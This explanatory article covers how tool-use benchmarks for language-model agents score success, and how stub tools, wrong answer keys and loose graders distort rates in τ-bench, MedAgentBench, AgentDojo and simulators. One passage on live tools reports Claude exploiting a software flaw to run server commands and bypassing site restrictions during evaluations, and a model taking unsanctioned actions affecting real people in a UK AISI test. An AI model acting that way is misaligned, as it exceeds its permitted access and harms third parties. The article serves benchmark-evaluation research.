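# Tool-use benchmarks for language-model agents: how stand-in tool replies, faulty answer keys and loose graders distort success rates

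## How does a tool-use benchmark turn an agent's actions into a score?

A tool-use benchmark is a standard test for language models that act through software. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions such as a flight search or a database query, and running the function calls it writes. The benchmark supplies a fixed set of tasks, checks each attempt automatically and reports a success rate, which is the share of tasks marked as successes. Developers rank models by these rates, and companies use them when choosing a model to deploy.

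The tools in a benchmark are usually stand-ins for real ones, somebody writes the answer key, and a program or a second model grades the agent's work. A fault in the tools, the answer key or the grader can change the success rate even if the agent does nothing differently.

### An airline cancellation, call by call

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents as customer-service staff for an invented airline and shop. The airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 test tasks; the shop has 115 tasks. A slightly simplified version of one of the paper's illustrations will serve as the running example. A customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking, number JK9O19, and to know how much she will get back. Suppose the ticket cost 255 dollars.

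Before the conversation starts, the harness (the software that prompts the model and runs its tool calls) gives the model the airline's written policy and a list of tools. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction the first model never sees.

After the customer makes her request, the agent asks for her user ID, booking number and reason, as the policy requires. It then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it calls `get_reservation_details` with the argument JK9O19. The harness, not the model, runs the function, which reads the airline's database. The harness then passes the result back to the model as an observation, in this case a short record showing a basic economy ticket created at 18:00 on 14 May 2024.

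The agent now applies the policy, which sets the current time at 15:00 on 15 May, 21 hours after the booking. Customers may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, so this cancellation is allowed. After 24 hours, a basic economy passenger needs travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling, unless the airline cancelled the flight. The agent describes the cancellation, asks the customer for an explicit yes, and calls `cancel_reservation` once she agrees. The function changes the database and returns the record with its status now "cancelled". The agent reads this second observation and tells the customer that her $255 refund is on its way.

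The cancellation tool doesn't enforce the 24-hour rule. Yao and colleagues built some rules into the code, so a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error, but they stated others only in the policy text. The tool would also cancel a three-week-old basic economy ticket, and the observation would look the same. The agent has to apply the rule correctly itself, which is much of what the task tests.

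Formally, this is a partially observable decision process. Each action maps the current environment state (the stored data that tools read and change) to a new state and produces an observation. The agent sees the observations but not the database, so it knows only what the tools return about the airline. The database side is ordinary Python code, so the same call in the same state always gets the same response. But a language model writes the customer's lines, so two runs of the same task can go quite differently.

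### The parts of a benchmark

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four tool-use tests, breaks a task into a user's request, a starting state, a set of tools and an expected outcome, or reference answer. An evaluator, or grader, then turns the full record of the run into a pass or a fail. In the cancellation task, the starting state is a database in which JK9O19 is still active. The expected outcome is one recorded action, cancelling JK9O19, plus the string "255", which the agent must mention to the customer.

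An answer key of this kind works only if the task has one correct outcome. If the customer's instructions had left the payment method open, for example, two correct runs could have ended with different databases, and the key would have matched at most one. To remove such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, read the record, tightened the wording and ran it again. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with little or no success. They concede that tuning the instructions with one particular agent introduces an implicit bias. Ambiguities that never affected this agent's runs could easily have remained.

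### Comparing calls, states and replies

Benchmarks differ most in what they hold up against the reference answer.

Some benchmarks compare the agent's function calls with a reference answer. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, tests whether a model can write correct function calls, and much of its grading checks the structure of a call without running the tool. In a typical item from the documentation for Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial port of the benchmark, a user rolls a die 20 times, with a 60% chance of a six on each roll, and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes. The model has one function available, and the reference answer calls it with n=20, k=5 and p=0.6, so a call with p=60 fails.

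Comparing an agent's calls with a reference is easy and precise for a single call, but it works less well when several routes lead to the same end. Suppose the reference trajectory, the sequence of calls that the benchmark lists as correct, is to look up JK9O19 and then cancel it. An agent that opens the customer's profile first has done nothing wrong, yet a strict comparison of sequences would fail it. A looser version requires only that every reference call appear somewhere in the run.

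Other benchmarks ignore the steps an agent took and check only the final state. τ-bench compares the entire database with the expected result, so an agent that cancels JK9O19 and also, by mistake, the customer's other trip will fail. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to cases where the simulated customer also has tools, such as the airplane-mode switch on her phone. It grades its new telecom tasks only on stated conditions, for instance that the phone has service again. These conditions allow several good solutions, but they can miss damage that nobody wrote a condition for. Comparing the whole database catches that damage but rejects any good ending that the designers did not foresee.

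MedAgentBench and AgentDojo similarly rely on the state of an environment. MedAgentBench sets clinical tasks in a simulated electronic health-record system. AgentDojo gives agents everyday tools such as email and banking, and plants hostile instructions in the data the tools return.

The remaining approach is to check the agent's reply. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between matching the whole reply, searching it for a required string, and asking an LLM judge, a language model used as a grader. LiveMCPBench tests agents on a large collection of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to software, and its judge assesses the record of the run. MCP-Atlas also uses many MCP servers, but its judge checks the agent's answer against a list of reference claims.

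An agent's reply is weak evidence that it acted. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that ends by writing "Your flight has been booked". The grader has to check the database to find out whether the booking exists. When a task only asks for information, the grader has to check the reply, because the database doesn't show what the agent told the user.

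### τ-bench's scoring rule

Since the customer in the example wants both an action and an answer, τ-bench checks both. The score for a run is

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the reference actions produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every required string. Because the factors multiply, one failure is enough to fail the run. The agent may look up whatever it likes on the way, since reading changes nothing.

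In one of the shop tasks, for example, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A run passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Many tasks include no question for the agent to answer, so they have no required strings and the score depends only on the database.

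Yao and colleagues acknowledge that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. They give the example of an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state. The same is true of an agent that cancels JK9O19 without waiting for confirmation.

Averaging r over tasks and repeated attempts gives the success rate, or pass^1. The benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, because an airline needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(c,k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of c. Six successes in eight attempts give 0.75 for k=1 and 15/28, or about 0.54, for k=2. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original experiments but long since overtaken,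 had a success rate of 61.2% and a pass^8 below 25% on the shop tasks.

Because there are only 50 airline tasks, one bad answer key can change an agent's airline score by up to two percentage points.

### False passes and false fails

Showing that a grader is wrong requires comparing its verdict with a better one. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts read the complete record of a run, including tool outputs and state changes, and decide whether the user got what she asked for. This took about eleven minutes per task, which is why nobody grades a whole leaderboard this way. Comparing the experts' verdicts with the grader's gives four cases.

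| | Grader marks success | Grader marks failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The run did the task** | Correct pass | False fail: the agent cancels JK9O19 properly but writes the refund as "two hundred and fifty-five dollars" |
| **The run did not do the task** | False pass: the agent cancels JK9O19 without the customer's consent | Correct fail |

Statisticians call a false pass a false positive and a false fail a false negative. The reported success rate equals the true rate plus the share of runs that are false passes, minus the share that are false fails. Suppose an agent really solves 20 of 50 tasks, and the grader adds eight false passes and three false fails. The reported rate is 25 out of 50 (50%), but the true rate is 40%. If the grader had made eight errors of each kind, the reported rate would have been correct even though the grader was wrong on 16 tasks.

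Random grading errors distort measures of consistency more than single-run success rates. If a grader wrongly fails one run in ten at random, a flawless agent has a pass^1 of 0.9 but a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 0.43, and a reader would conclude that the agent is erratic.

The table concerns the last step, in which the benchmark turns what happened into a verdict. Zhu and colleagues, whose paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, say this step should have outcome validity, meaning that a positive result shows that the agent succeeded and a negative one shows that it did not. For the step before it, they require task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. A task lacks this validity if an agent can pass it by a shortcut, or if a capable agent cannot finish it because a tool is down.

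If booking JK9O19 is three weeks old and has no insurance, the correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty message also leaves it unchanged, so it passes without reading the policy. Zhu and colleagues find this gap in 38% of the airline tasks. They first present it as a failure of task validity, since the agent can pass without knowing the ticket rules. They later list it under failed checks for outcome validity, because the grader treats an unchanged database as proof of a refusal. Both classifications are defensible, so the two terms are more useful for locating a fault than for sorting faults into separate categories.

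### Three places where the cancellation can be mis-scored

The first is the observation. In the original task, the agent's decision depends on one field in the record, the time of booking. If the lookup is replaced with a stub, a stand-in that returns a fixed or minimal reply, that field may be missing. If a simulated tool makes up a plausible record instead, the date may be wrong. The agent could reason perfectly and still refuse a cancellation that it should have made. Conversely, a stub for `cancel_reservation` could report "cancelled" whatever arguments it receives, so an agent that mistyped the booking number would never find out.

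The reference answer can itself be wrong. The cleaned version of the airline test on Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, keeps 26 of the 50 tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page. Some tasks were dropped because their answer keys cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. If the key for the three-week-old ticket had this fault, an agent that followed the policy and refused to cancel would get a false fail, while one that cancelled anyway would get a false pass, so the task would rank them in the wrong order. A key can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a τ²-bench flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned for, which the test counted as a failure.

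The grader, which is the last step, can give a wrong score even when the stand-in tools behave like the real ones and the answer key is correct. In the example, the agent's message must contain the string "255". If the agent cancels the booking but promises the customer a refund of 1255 dollars, the run still passes, because the database matches the expected state and "1255" contains "255".

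## What happens when a tool reports success without doing the work?

MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on simulated health records, has a flaw similar to that of the hypothetical cancellation tool that reports "cancelled" whatever arguments it receives. Half of its 300 tasks only require the agent to look something up. The other 150, the action tasks, can involve adding an entry to a patient's record, such as a vital sign, a drug order or a referral. When the agent sends the entry, the harness replies that the request succeeded but doesn't change the record.

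### The route of a referral

*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a healthcare model of the same name, describes an action task in which the agent must refer patient S2016972 to orthopaedic surgery. The record system follows FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data in which software reads records with GET requests and creates them with POST requests. To make the referral, the agent must write a POST request with the correct procedure code, patient, time and clinical note, and with the priority "stat", meaning urgent.

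With the benchmark's original harness, the run goes like this:

1. The agent writes the request, which consists of an address on the record server and a block of data, the payload.
2. The harness checks that the payload is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. It doesn't send the request to the server.
3. The harness returns the observation "POST request accepted and executed successfully".
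4. The agent has no reason to doubt this, so it ends the run.
5. The grader searches the transcript for POST requests that received the "POST request accepted" message, and compares their contents with what the task requires.

A referral with the priority "routine" fails at the last step. Kimi-K2.6, the model Chen and colleagues built theirs from, made this mistake.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) traced this problem through the source code. The harness returns a success message without writing the order to the server, and the grader treats that message as evidence of the write, so nothing inside the benchmark can reveal that the write never happened. In 60 of the 150 action tasks, the grader uses only the transcript. In the other 90, the right action depends on the patient's data (for example, the agent should order potassium only if the patient's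 latest level is low), so the grader also queries the live server, but it still looks for the order itself in the transcript. The grader doesn't check the server for a new record in any of the 150 tasks.

A separate experiment confirmed this. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open-weight models on 50 tasks from the action families, repeating each task five times at each of two randomness settings, for 1,000 runs in all. The agents sent 189 payloads for referrals and other service requests, but the server held no service requests afterwards.

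### What the published rates measure

The benchmark's paper gives action success rates for 12 models, ranging from 0% to 71.33%. The highest-scoring model wrote an acceptable request, or rightly wrote none when the patient needed no order, in 107 of the 150 action tasks. Nobody measured how often a patient's record ended up correct. The paper's headline figure of 69.67%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, combines the action tasks with 150 lookup tasks, which don't have this problem.

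The MedAgentBench paper explains that the harness forwards only GET requests, because the environment "takes around 90 seconds to start", and that it answers a POST by reporting success to the agent. The paper also describes the grading as a set of sanity checks on the payload. But the agent is given a prompt that explains how to write calls and a list of tools adapted from the FHIR standard, and neither indicates that the harness discards every write.

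The server's failure to save orders may not matter much for judging whether a model can write a correct one. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) made 416 copies of correct runs and planted one clinical error in each. The benchmark's grader failed 91% of them, including every run with a wrong patient, dose, unit or code. In all 38 runs it passed, the planted error was the deletion of a laboratory check that should come before the order. Because the server saves nothing, Ghafouri treats the agents' requests as proposed orders, which is a fair description of what the action success rate counts.

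The loss of feedback seems more serious. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses on the real record server. The server created the referral when it was sent to the address for service requests, but returned an error and created nothing when it was sent to the general address one level up. MedAgentBench returns its success message in both cases. The agents did confuse the two addresses. With Llama-3.1-8B at the more random setting, 43 tasks produced at least one order, and in 12 of these the repeated runs sent their orders to different addresses.

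The runs with these misdirected orders all failed, so none of the experiment's 251 passes came from a run that had used an address the server would refuse. The agents never saw the error message that might have led them to correct the address and try again. A stub that always reports success can therefore lower a success rate as well as raise it. It can also confuse a careful agent, which may search for the referral it has just made, find nothing, and send it again.

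The two models in this experiment are much weaker than the leading ones, and newer harnesses make such slips less likely. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues replaced the hand-written requests with structured tools and rewrote the prompt in *MedAgentBench v2*. Their agent, using GPT-4.1, reached a success rate of 91%, and 98% once it could keep notes on earlier failures. By July 2026, Chen, Qi and colleagues had measured success rates of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Their harness also records each write without changing the server, so these much higher rates still measure the requests agents send rather than changes made on the server.

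A reader who sees only a MedAgentBench score will have trouble guessing that the benchmark places no orders. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* listed the benchmark under the label "Medical agent task completion". Buntz (2026), in *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI*, gave Claude Opus 4.5's score as 92.3% and described the test as covering "workflows like scheduling and lab orders". Neither Anthropic nor Buntz mentioned that the orders aren't placed.

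### Turning a tool's description into a test

The main audit by Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang checked whether tools that are supposed to change stored data do what they report. It covers 34 such tools: 3 in MedAgentBench, 19 in τ²-bench, 7 in AgentDojo and 5 in MM-ToolSandbox, a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text. All of these stand-ins are ordinary code, which makes them easier to check than tools whose replies a language model invents. Earlier audits, such as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compare the grader's verdict with the outcome of the run and assume that the tools did what they reported.

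Each tool has a contract, a file of clauses that a program can check. A clause might state what must be true before the call, what the call should change or leave alone, or which arguments should affect the result. Most clauses quote a line of the tool's documentation, and a validator confirms that the quoted words appear there.

Somebody still has to translate the English sentence into a logical condition, and a misreading would produce a wrong verdict. To test how consistent the translation is, two sets of AI sessions wrote contracts for the same tools. On the four tools that allowed a fair comparison, the contracts gave the same result in 98 of 99 tests. Both sets used the same family of models, so this doesn't show that two people would agree.

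To test a clause, the checker builds a fresh copy of the environment, takes a snapshot of its data, calls the tool with suitable arguments, and takes another snapshot. It then marks the clause as satisfied, violated or untested. A person reads the source code to confirm any violation. On τ²-bench, the checker could not test 96 of 180 clauses. MedAgentBench lacks the connecting software that the checker needs, so it was audited entirely by hand.

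They sort the faults into six classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool returns a success message, but the change it describes is absent | MedAgentBench confirms a referral that the server never stores |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool accepts a call that its description rules out | τ²-bench's `refuel_data` sells mobile data for a suspended phone line |
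| Ignored argument | An argument that should matter has no influence on the stored data | AgentDojo's `reserve_car_rental` never stores the time at which the rental ends |
| Partial effect | One call makes some of the expected changes and omits others | τ²-bench's `cancel_reservation` cancels a booking but doesn't free the seats |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls leaves the data in a state that should be impossible | Hypothetical: after several bookings, a flight has more passengers than seats |
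| Reset leak | Changes survive the reset that should restore the original data | Hypothetical: booking JK9O19 is already cancelled when the next run starts |

The last two examples are hypothetical because the audit found no such fault in a published benchmark. The auditors defined these classes anyway and tried to test for them by planting faults. MedAgentBench grades a write by its success message, but this falls outside the six classes because it is a fault of the grader.

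Every simulated environment simplifies, and the audit treats a simplification as harmless if the interface discloses it to the agent and as a defect if not. A remark in a paper or a note in the code doesn't count as disclosure. The developers of τ²-bench knew that their cancellation tool doesn't free the seats, and had it write "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log. The audit still lists this as a fault because the agent never sees the log. It ranks the fault below the others, though, because the expectation that seats become free again also comes from the developers' notes, which the agent doesn't see either.

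Under this rule, developers can repair a defect by changing the description instead of the code. That makes sense for judging whether the agent got a fair test, which is all the rule is meant to cover. It is less helpful to people who read the scores. A note in MedAgentBench's prompt that the harness discards all writes would correctly inform the agent, but the action success rate would still count requests. An agent told that its orders aren't real may also take less care over them than it would in a hospital.

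### Selling data for a suspended phone line

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent can use `refuel_data` to sell a customer more mobile data. According to its description, the tool requires an active line and raises an error if a check fails. But the developers have commented out the code that should enforce this, so it doesn't run.

The contract's clause for this rule requires the line named in the call to have the status "Active". Otherwise, the tool must raise an error and change nothing. The checker searched the benchmark's data for a case that breaks the rule and found L1009, a suspended line belonging to customer C1003. It then called the tool to add 40 gigabytes to that line. Instead of raising an error, the tool increased the line's additional data from 0 to 40 gigabytes, created a draft bill for $80, and returned a message that it had successfully added the data.

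A fault like this changes a success rate only if the grader's verdict depends on data the tool got wrong, a run triggers the fault, and the verdict differs from the one a working tool would have led to. Bellibatlu and his co-authors looked at each condition separately.

The grader reads the affected data in 1,135 of the 2,285 tasks in the full telecom task file. The τ²-bench paper uses only about 114 of those 2,285. The fault could matter in any task where the grader reads the affected data, but this count doesn't show whether it does.

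Ten reference trajectories were replayed, five from tasks that use `refuel_data` and five from airline tasks that use `cancel_reservation`, and none triggered either fault. The phone-line result holds well beyond the five replayed, because the reference trajectories of 1,120 tasks all make the same `refuel_data` call and none makes it on an inactive line. But reference trajectories are correct solutions, so they don't sell data for a suspended line, and they leave out mistakes that agents make. The plan had been to replay real agent runs, but none were available.

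They therefore built faulty runs by hand, adding a call that suspends the line just before the refuel to the reference trajectory of each of the 1,120 tasks. In a second version, they also reactivated the line after the refuel. They ran each sequence with the tool as published and with a repaired tool that enforces the rule.

| Constructed sequence | Runs the grader passed with the published tool | Runs the grader passed with the repaired tool |
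|---|---|---|
| Suspend the line, refuel | 312 of 1,120 | 0 of 1,120 |
| Suspend the line, refuel, reactivate the line | 1,120 of 1,120 | 0 of 1,120 |

With the shorter sequence, 808 runs failed even with the published tool, because the line was still suspended at the end and this broke other conditions that the grader checks on the customer's side. When the line was reactivated, the grader passed every run in which the tool broke its own rule and failed every run in which the tool followed it.

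The failures with the repaired tool are reasonable, because the tool refuses the sale and the customer doesn't get her data. The passes are wrong, since the agent got the customer billed for data on a line that wasn't eligible for it. The runs also follow a fixed script. A real agent that received the error could reactivate the line, call the tool again and pass legitimately, so repairing the tool needn't lower scores much.

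### Why 1,120 runs don't show how common the problem is

The experiment proves that the fault can change a verdict, but it can't show how often this happens, because the authors chose the agent's actions. They built one run of each kind for each of the 1,120 tasks whose reference trajectory uses the tool. That number doesn't measure how often agents try to sell data for a suspended line.

The effect on a success rate is easy to write down:

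change in success rate = (share of runs that trigger the fault) × (share of those runs whose verdict changes)

In the constructed runs, the last factor is 1 for the sequence that reactivates the line and 312/1,120, or about 0.28, for the one that doesn't. Nobody has measured the other factor, which is how often runs sell data for a suspended line. If one run in 200 did, the fault would add at most half a percentage point to the success rate, and if none did, it would add nothing. Searching the stored runs behind a leaderboard for such calls would supply the missing number and show whether some models benefit more than others.

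The same experiment came out differently for `cancel_reservation`, the tool that doesn't free the seats. It added a new booking and its cancellation to the end of the reference trajectory in each of seven airline tasks. One task could not be run. The other six failed with both the published tool and a repaired one, because the airline grader compares the whole database with the expected state, and the added booking alone made them differ. The grader's strictness masked the tool's fault, at least in these runs, so the fault's effect on scores depends on the grader.

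The same caution applies to MedAgentBench. Its fault affects every write, so agents certainly encounter it, but no one has compared scores on the action tasks with and without working writes. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang therefore don't attribute any published figure to any of the defects they found.

### How common are such faults in AgentDojo?

AgentDojo is the only one of the four benchmarks where the audit can support a rate of tools that mislead agents. The auditors eventually wrote contracts for all 25 AgentDojo tools that change stored data, and at least five of these (20%) don't do what their descriptions lead an agent to expect.

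The tool `reserve_car_rental` includes the end time in its success message but doesn't store it, so even an agent that reads the reply carefully will believe it was stored. Another tool, `update_scheduled_transaction`, changes a planned bank payment. To turn a monthly payment into a single one, the agent sets the argument `recurring` to false. The code changes the setting only when the new value is true, so the payment stays monthly, but the tool still reports that it has updated the transaction. `update_user_info`, which edits a user's personal details, has the same kind of fault.

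According to its description, `invite_user_to_slack` sends an invitation to the user's email address, but the code never reads the address. The last of the five, `cancel_calendar_event`, only marks an event as cancelled. Its description leads the agent to expect the event to disappear from the calendar, but both tools that list events still return it. An agent that cancels a meeting and then checks the calendar may well conclude that the cancellation failed.

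These faults may have little effect on AgentDojo's scores. None of the benchmark's travel tasks calls `reserve_car_rental`. In the four banking tasks whose reference trajectories use `update_scheduled_transaction`, the agent has to change an amount or a recipient, which doesn't involve the faulty argument.

The 20% is a minimum. The checker crashed on three tools that take lists as arguments. One of them adds participants to a calendar event, and its source code has no way to send the emails mentioned in its description. The other 17 tools passed, but the checker misses most faults, so a pass is weak evidence that a tool works.

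Of 51 faults planted in real tools to measure this, the checker caught 11 and missed 33, and the remaining seven ended in errors or couldn't be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause covering the fault, but none of the calls the checker tried revealed a difference. Some of these planted faults may have had no effect. In a small artificial environment, where a separate program altered the code without regard to the six classes, 225 of the 229 changes that affected a tool's behaviour went undetected.

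False alarms were rarer. All 25 of the checker's flags in the tests with planted faults were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. In one of these, a call set a booking's baggage to the number of bags it already had. The data didn't change, so the checker flagged the tool as having ignored the argument.

A violation is therefore good evidence once somebody has confirmed it in the source code, but a clean result is weak evidence. Manual reading also produced seven of the eight confirmed findings in the main audit, and a simple scanner that looks for suspicious patterns without running the code produced the other. The checker made one real discovery, `cancel_calendar_event`, which was among 12 AgentDojo tools that the authors had selected before auditing any of them.

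The rate can't be generalized to other benchmarks. The auditors chose MedAgentBench and τ²-bench because they already knew of defects in them, and included only a few hand-picked tools from MM-ToolSandbox. Even in AgentDojo, they knew of four of the five faulty tools before they completed the set.

### Reports to the maintainers

On 12 September 2026, the authors reported their findings to the teams behind MedAgentBench, τ²-bench and AgentDojo, with instructions for reproducing the faults and proposed fixes. They had confirmed that day that the main faults were still in the current code. Twelve days later they sent the AgentDojo team the additional faults, including the one in the calendar. MM-ToolSandbox doesn't accept outside reports, so the authors didn't send its developers one. One of its tools takes an argument for sorting results but never passes it on.

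Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang report no reply from the three teams, and they had committed themselves in advance to drawing no conclusions from silence.

Fixing `refuel_data` means changing a few lines of code. MedAgentBench needs more work, because a harness that really stores each order has to restore the original records before the next run. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is feasible by giving each task its own record server in an isolated container, where the agent's tools create orders. Even without storing orders, it would help to tell the agent when the server refuses a request. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out in *Same Patient, Different Order*, a refused request leaves nothing to undo, so the time it takes to restart the environment is no reason to keep refusals from the agent.

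## Do simulated tools give the same scores as real ones?

The crudest stand-in tools confirm every order and store nothing. Many benchmarks use better ones, whose replies look much like those of a real service. Designers could instead connect agents to live tools, but those cause other problems.

### Why benchmarks avoid live tools

Live tools can stop working. The 2023 benchmark ToolBench let agents call many online services listed on RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another). In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to these APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the failed calls were to services that were no longer available, and some lacked authorization. When the team reran four of the original agents on one group of ToolBench tasks, all four scored lower than the ToolBench paper had reported.

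Tool outages alone can change an agent's success rate. Guo and colleagues made 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked return an error message, and the agents' scores fell sharply. Two laboratories that test the same agent a few months apart could therefore get quite different success rates.

Live tools also let an agent do real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic judged the impact minimal but has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute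 no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs of one such test, a model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Some tools also need a personal account. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated versions of applications such as Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark, because a public benchmark can't include real people's messages and calendars.

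### Four kinds of stand-in

The simplest substitute for a real tool is a recording of its replies. StableToolBench's server stores each reply under the name of the API and the exact arguments of the call, and returns it whenever an agent makes the same call again. This keeps scores reproducible, but the server has no recording for a new call. Its initial collection, taken from ToolBench's own data, covered less than 12% of the calls that agents made. After many more experiments had added to it, the collection covered about 97% of the calls from agents whose earlier runs it contained, and between 76% and 91% for newer ones. A recording also can't reflect what the agent has done. If an agent cancels booking JK9O19 and looks it up again, the recorded reply will still show an active ticket.

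When StableToolBench has no recording of a call, its server tries the real API. If that fails, the server prompts GPT-4 Turbo to make up a reply from the API's documentation and up to five real calls. A model prompted this way can answer any request, but it has only this information about the tool, and documentation often omits constraints and error handling. The server also saves the made-up replies with the recordings, so a later agent may receive one of them.

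A third option is to train a model on real traffic. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected about 95,000 pairs of requests and replies for roughly 7,500 APIs, some recorded from real calls and others written by GPT-4o. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to produce the replies. The resulting simulator, MirrorAPI, can learn API behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention. But they removed replies that contradicted the documentation, along with most failed calls, keeping only about 10,000 failures caused by faulty arguments. MirrorAPI's training data therefore underrepresents the dropped connections and incorrect documentation that agents encounter in practice.

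The prompted model and MirrorAPI both generate each reply from the request and the documentation. Neither uses a database, so two replies in the same run may contradict each other.

A simulated tool built from ordinary code and stored data keeps track of earlier changes. In τ-bench's airline, for example, a lookup after a cancellation shows the cancelled ticket. But the simulation lacks any behaviour the programmer left out, such as the check on suspended phone lines missing from τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the code instead. Annotators made valid calls to the real applications through test accounts, a model produced faulty variants (a missing field, a number out of range, two arguments that contradict each other), and the team recorded how the real tools responded. For each tool, a model then wrote a Python program that reproduces the recorded behaviour. This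 takes less work than programming every rule by hand, but the program can still miss a rule that none of the recorded calls triggered.

### A plausible reply can be the wrong one

If a simulated lookup gives 2 May as the date of booking JK9O19 when the real record has 14 May, the reply is plausible but not faithful. An agent that follows the policy will then wrongly refuse to cancel the booking and fail the task.

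A simulator can produce the same success rate as the real tools without giving faithful replies. If it gets another date wrong in the opposite direction, an agent that misreads the policy might pass a task it would otherwise have failed. The two errors would cancel out in the average, even though the simulator changed the verdict on both tasks. If every reply and every change to the stored data were faithful, the success rates would be equal apart from the agent's own randomness. Plausible replies don't guarantee faithfulness or an equal success rate.

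StableToolBench's realism test measured how plausible its simulated replies looked. Guo and colleagues took 70 working APIs, showed three annotators pairs of replies to the same call, one real and one simulated, and asked which looked more like an actual API response. The annotators often called it a tie, but when they chose, they picked the simulated reply more often than the real one. In a further check of 50 simulated replies, a human evaluator found that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

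The preference for simulated replies is a reason for caution about the test. Real services return odd formats and unhelpful messages, so a faithful copy might look less convincing than a clean invention. Guo and colleagues argue that if an agent asks for today's weather, the simulator needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the actual one.

A simulated reply that differs from the real one is defensible when the grader checks only whether the agent handled the tool sensibly. An agent that receives 12 degrees and reports 12 degrees has done its job, even if it is 17 degrees outside. The difference becomes a problem when the answer key contains a value from the real tool, or when a later step depends on the number, for example if the user wants to cancel a picnic below 15 degrees.

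### Comparing replies to the same call

MirrorAPI's evaluation used a stricter test. Guo and colleagues sent the same requests to real APIs and to several simulators, and converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning. They then scored how closely the real and simulated vectors aligned, with 100 meaning that they pointed in the same direction.

| Calls tested | GPT-4o, prompted | MirrorAPI, trained |
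|---|---|---|
| Failed calls to APIs outside the training data | 36.0 | 94.1 |
| Successful calls to APIs outside the training data | 63.1 | 69.9 |
| Successful calls to APIs in the training data | 52.8 to 55.8 | 88.7 to 94.2 |

The table's first row shows that prompted models reproduced API failures badly. Even o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored only 37.2 on them. The earlier realism test was unlikely to reveal this weakness because its annotators compared replies from APIs that worked.

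Failed calls matter because an agent learns from them that it has used a wrong argument. But a low similarity score could mean that GPT-4o answered a faulty request as if it were valid, or that it refused the request in different words. Only the first would mislead an agent much. Error messages also tend to follow a few patterns, so a trained model may find them easy to copy. On successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, where the content varies more, MirrorAPI's advantage was under seven points.

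*MCP-Persona* treats whether a simulated tool accepts a call separately from how it words the reply. Wang and colleagues took 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools; half the calls had succeeded and half had failed. A simulator might fail on a call because its data lacks the right user, so they reconstructed the data as it was before each real call and loaded it into the simulator. They then checked whether the simulated tool accepted or rejected each call as the real one had.

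The generated code agreed with the real tool on 47 of the 50 calls, or 94%. A simulator that had only the documentation agreed on 29, or 58%, not much better than chance. It accepted eight of the 25 calls that the real tool had rejected, and rejected 13 of the 25 that the real tool had accepted, often because it enforced constraints that did not exist.

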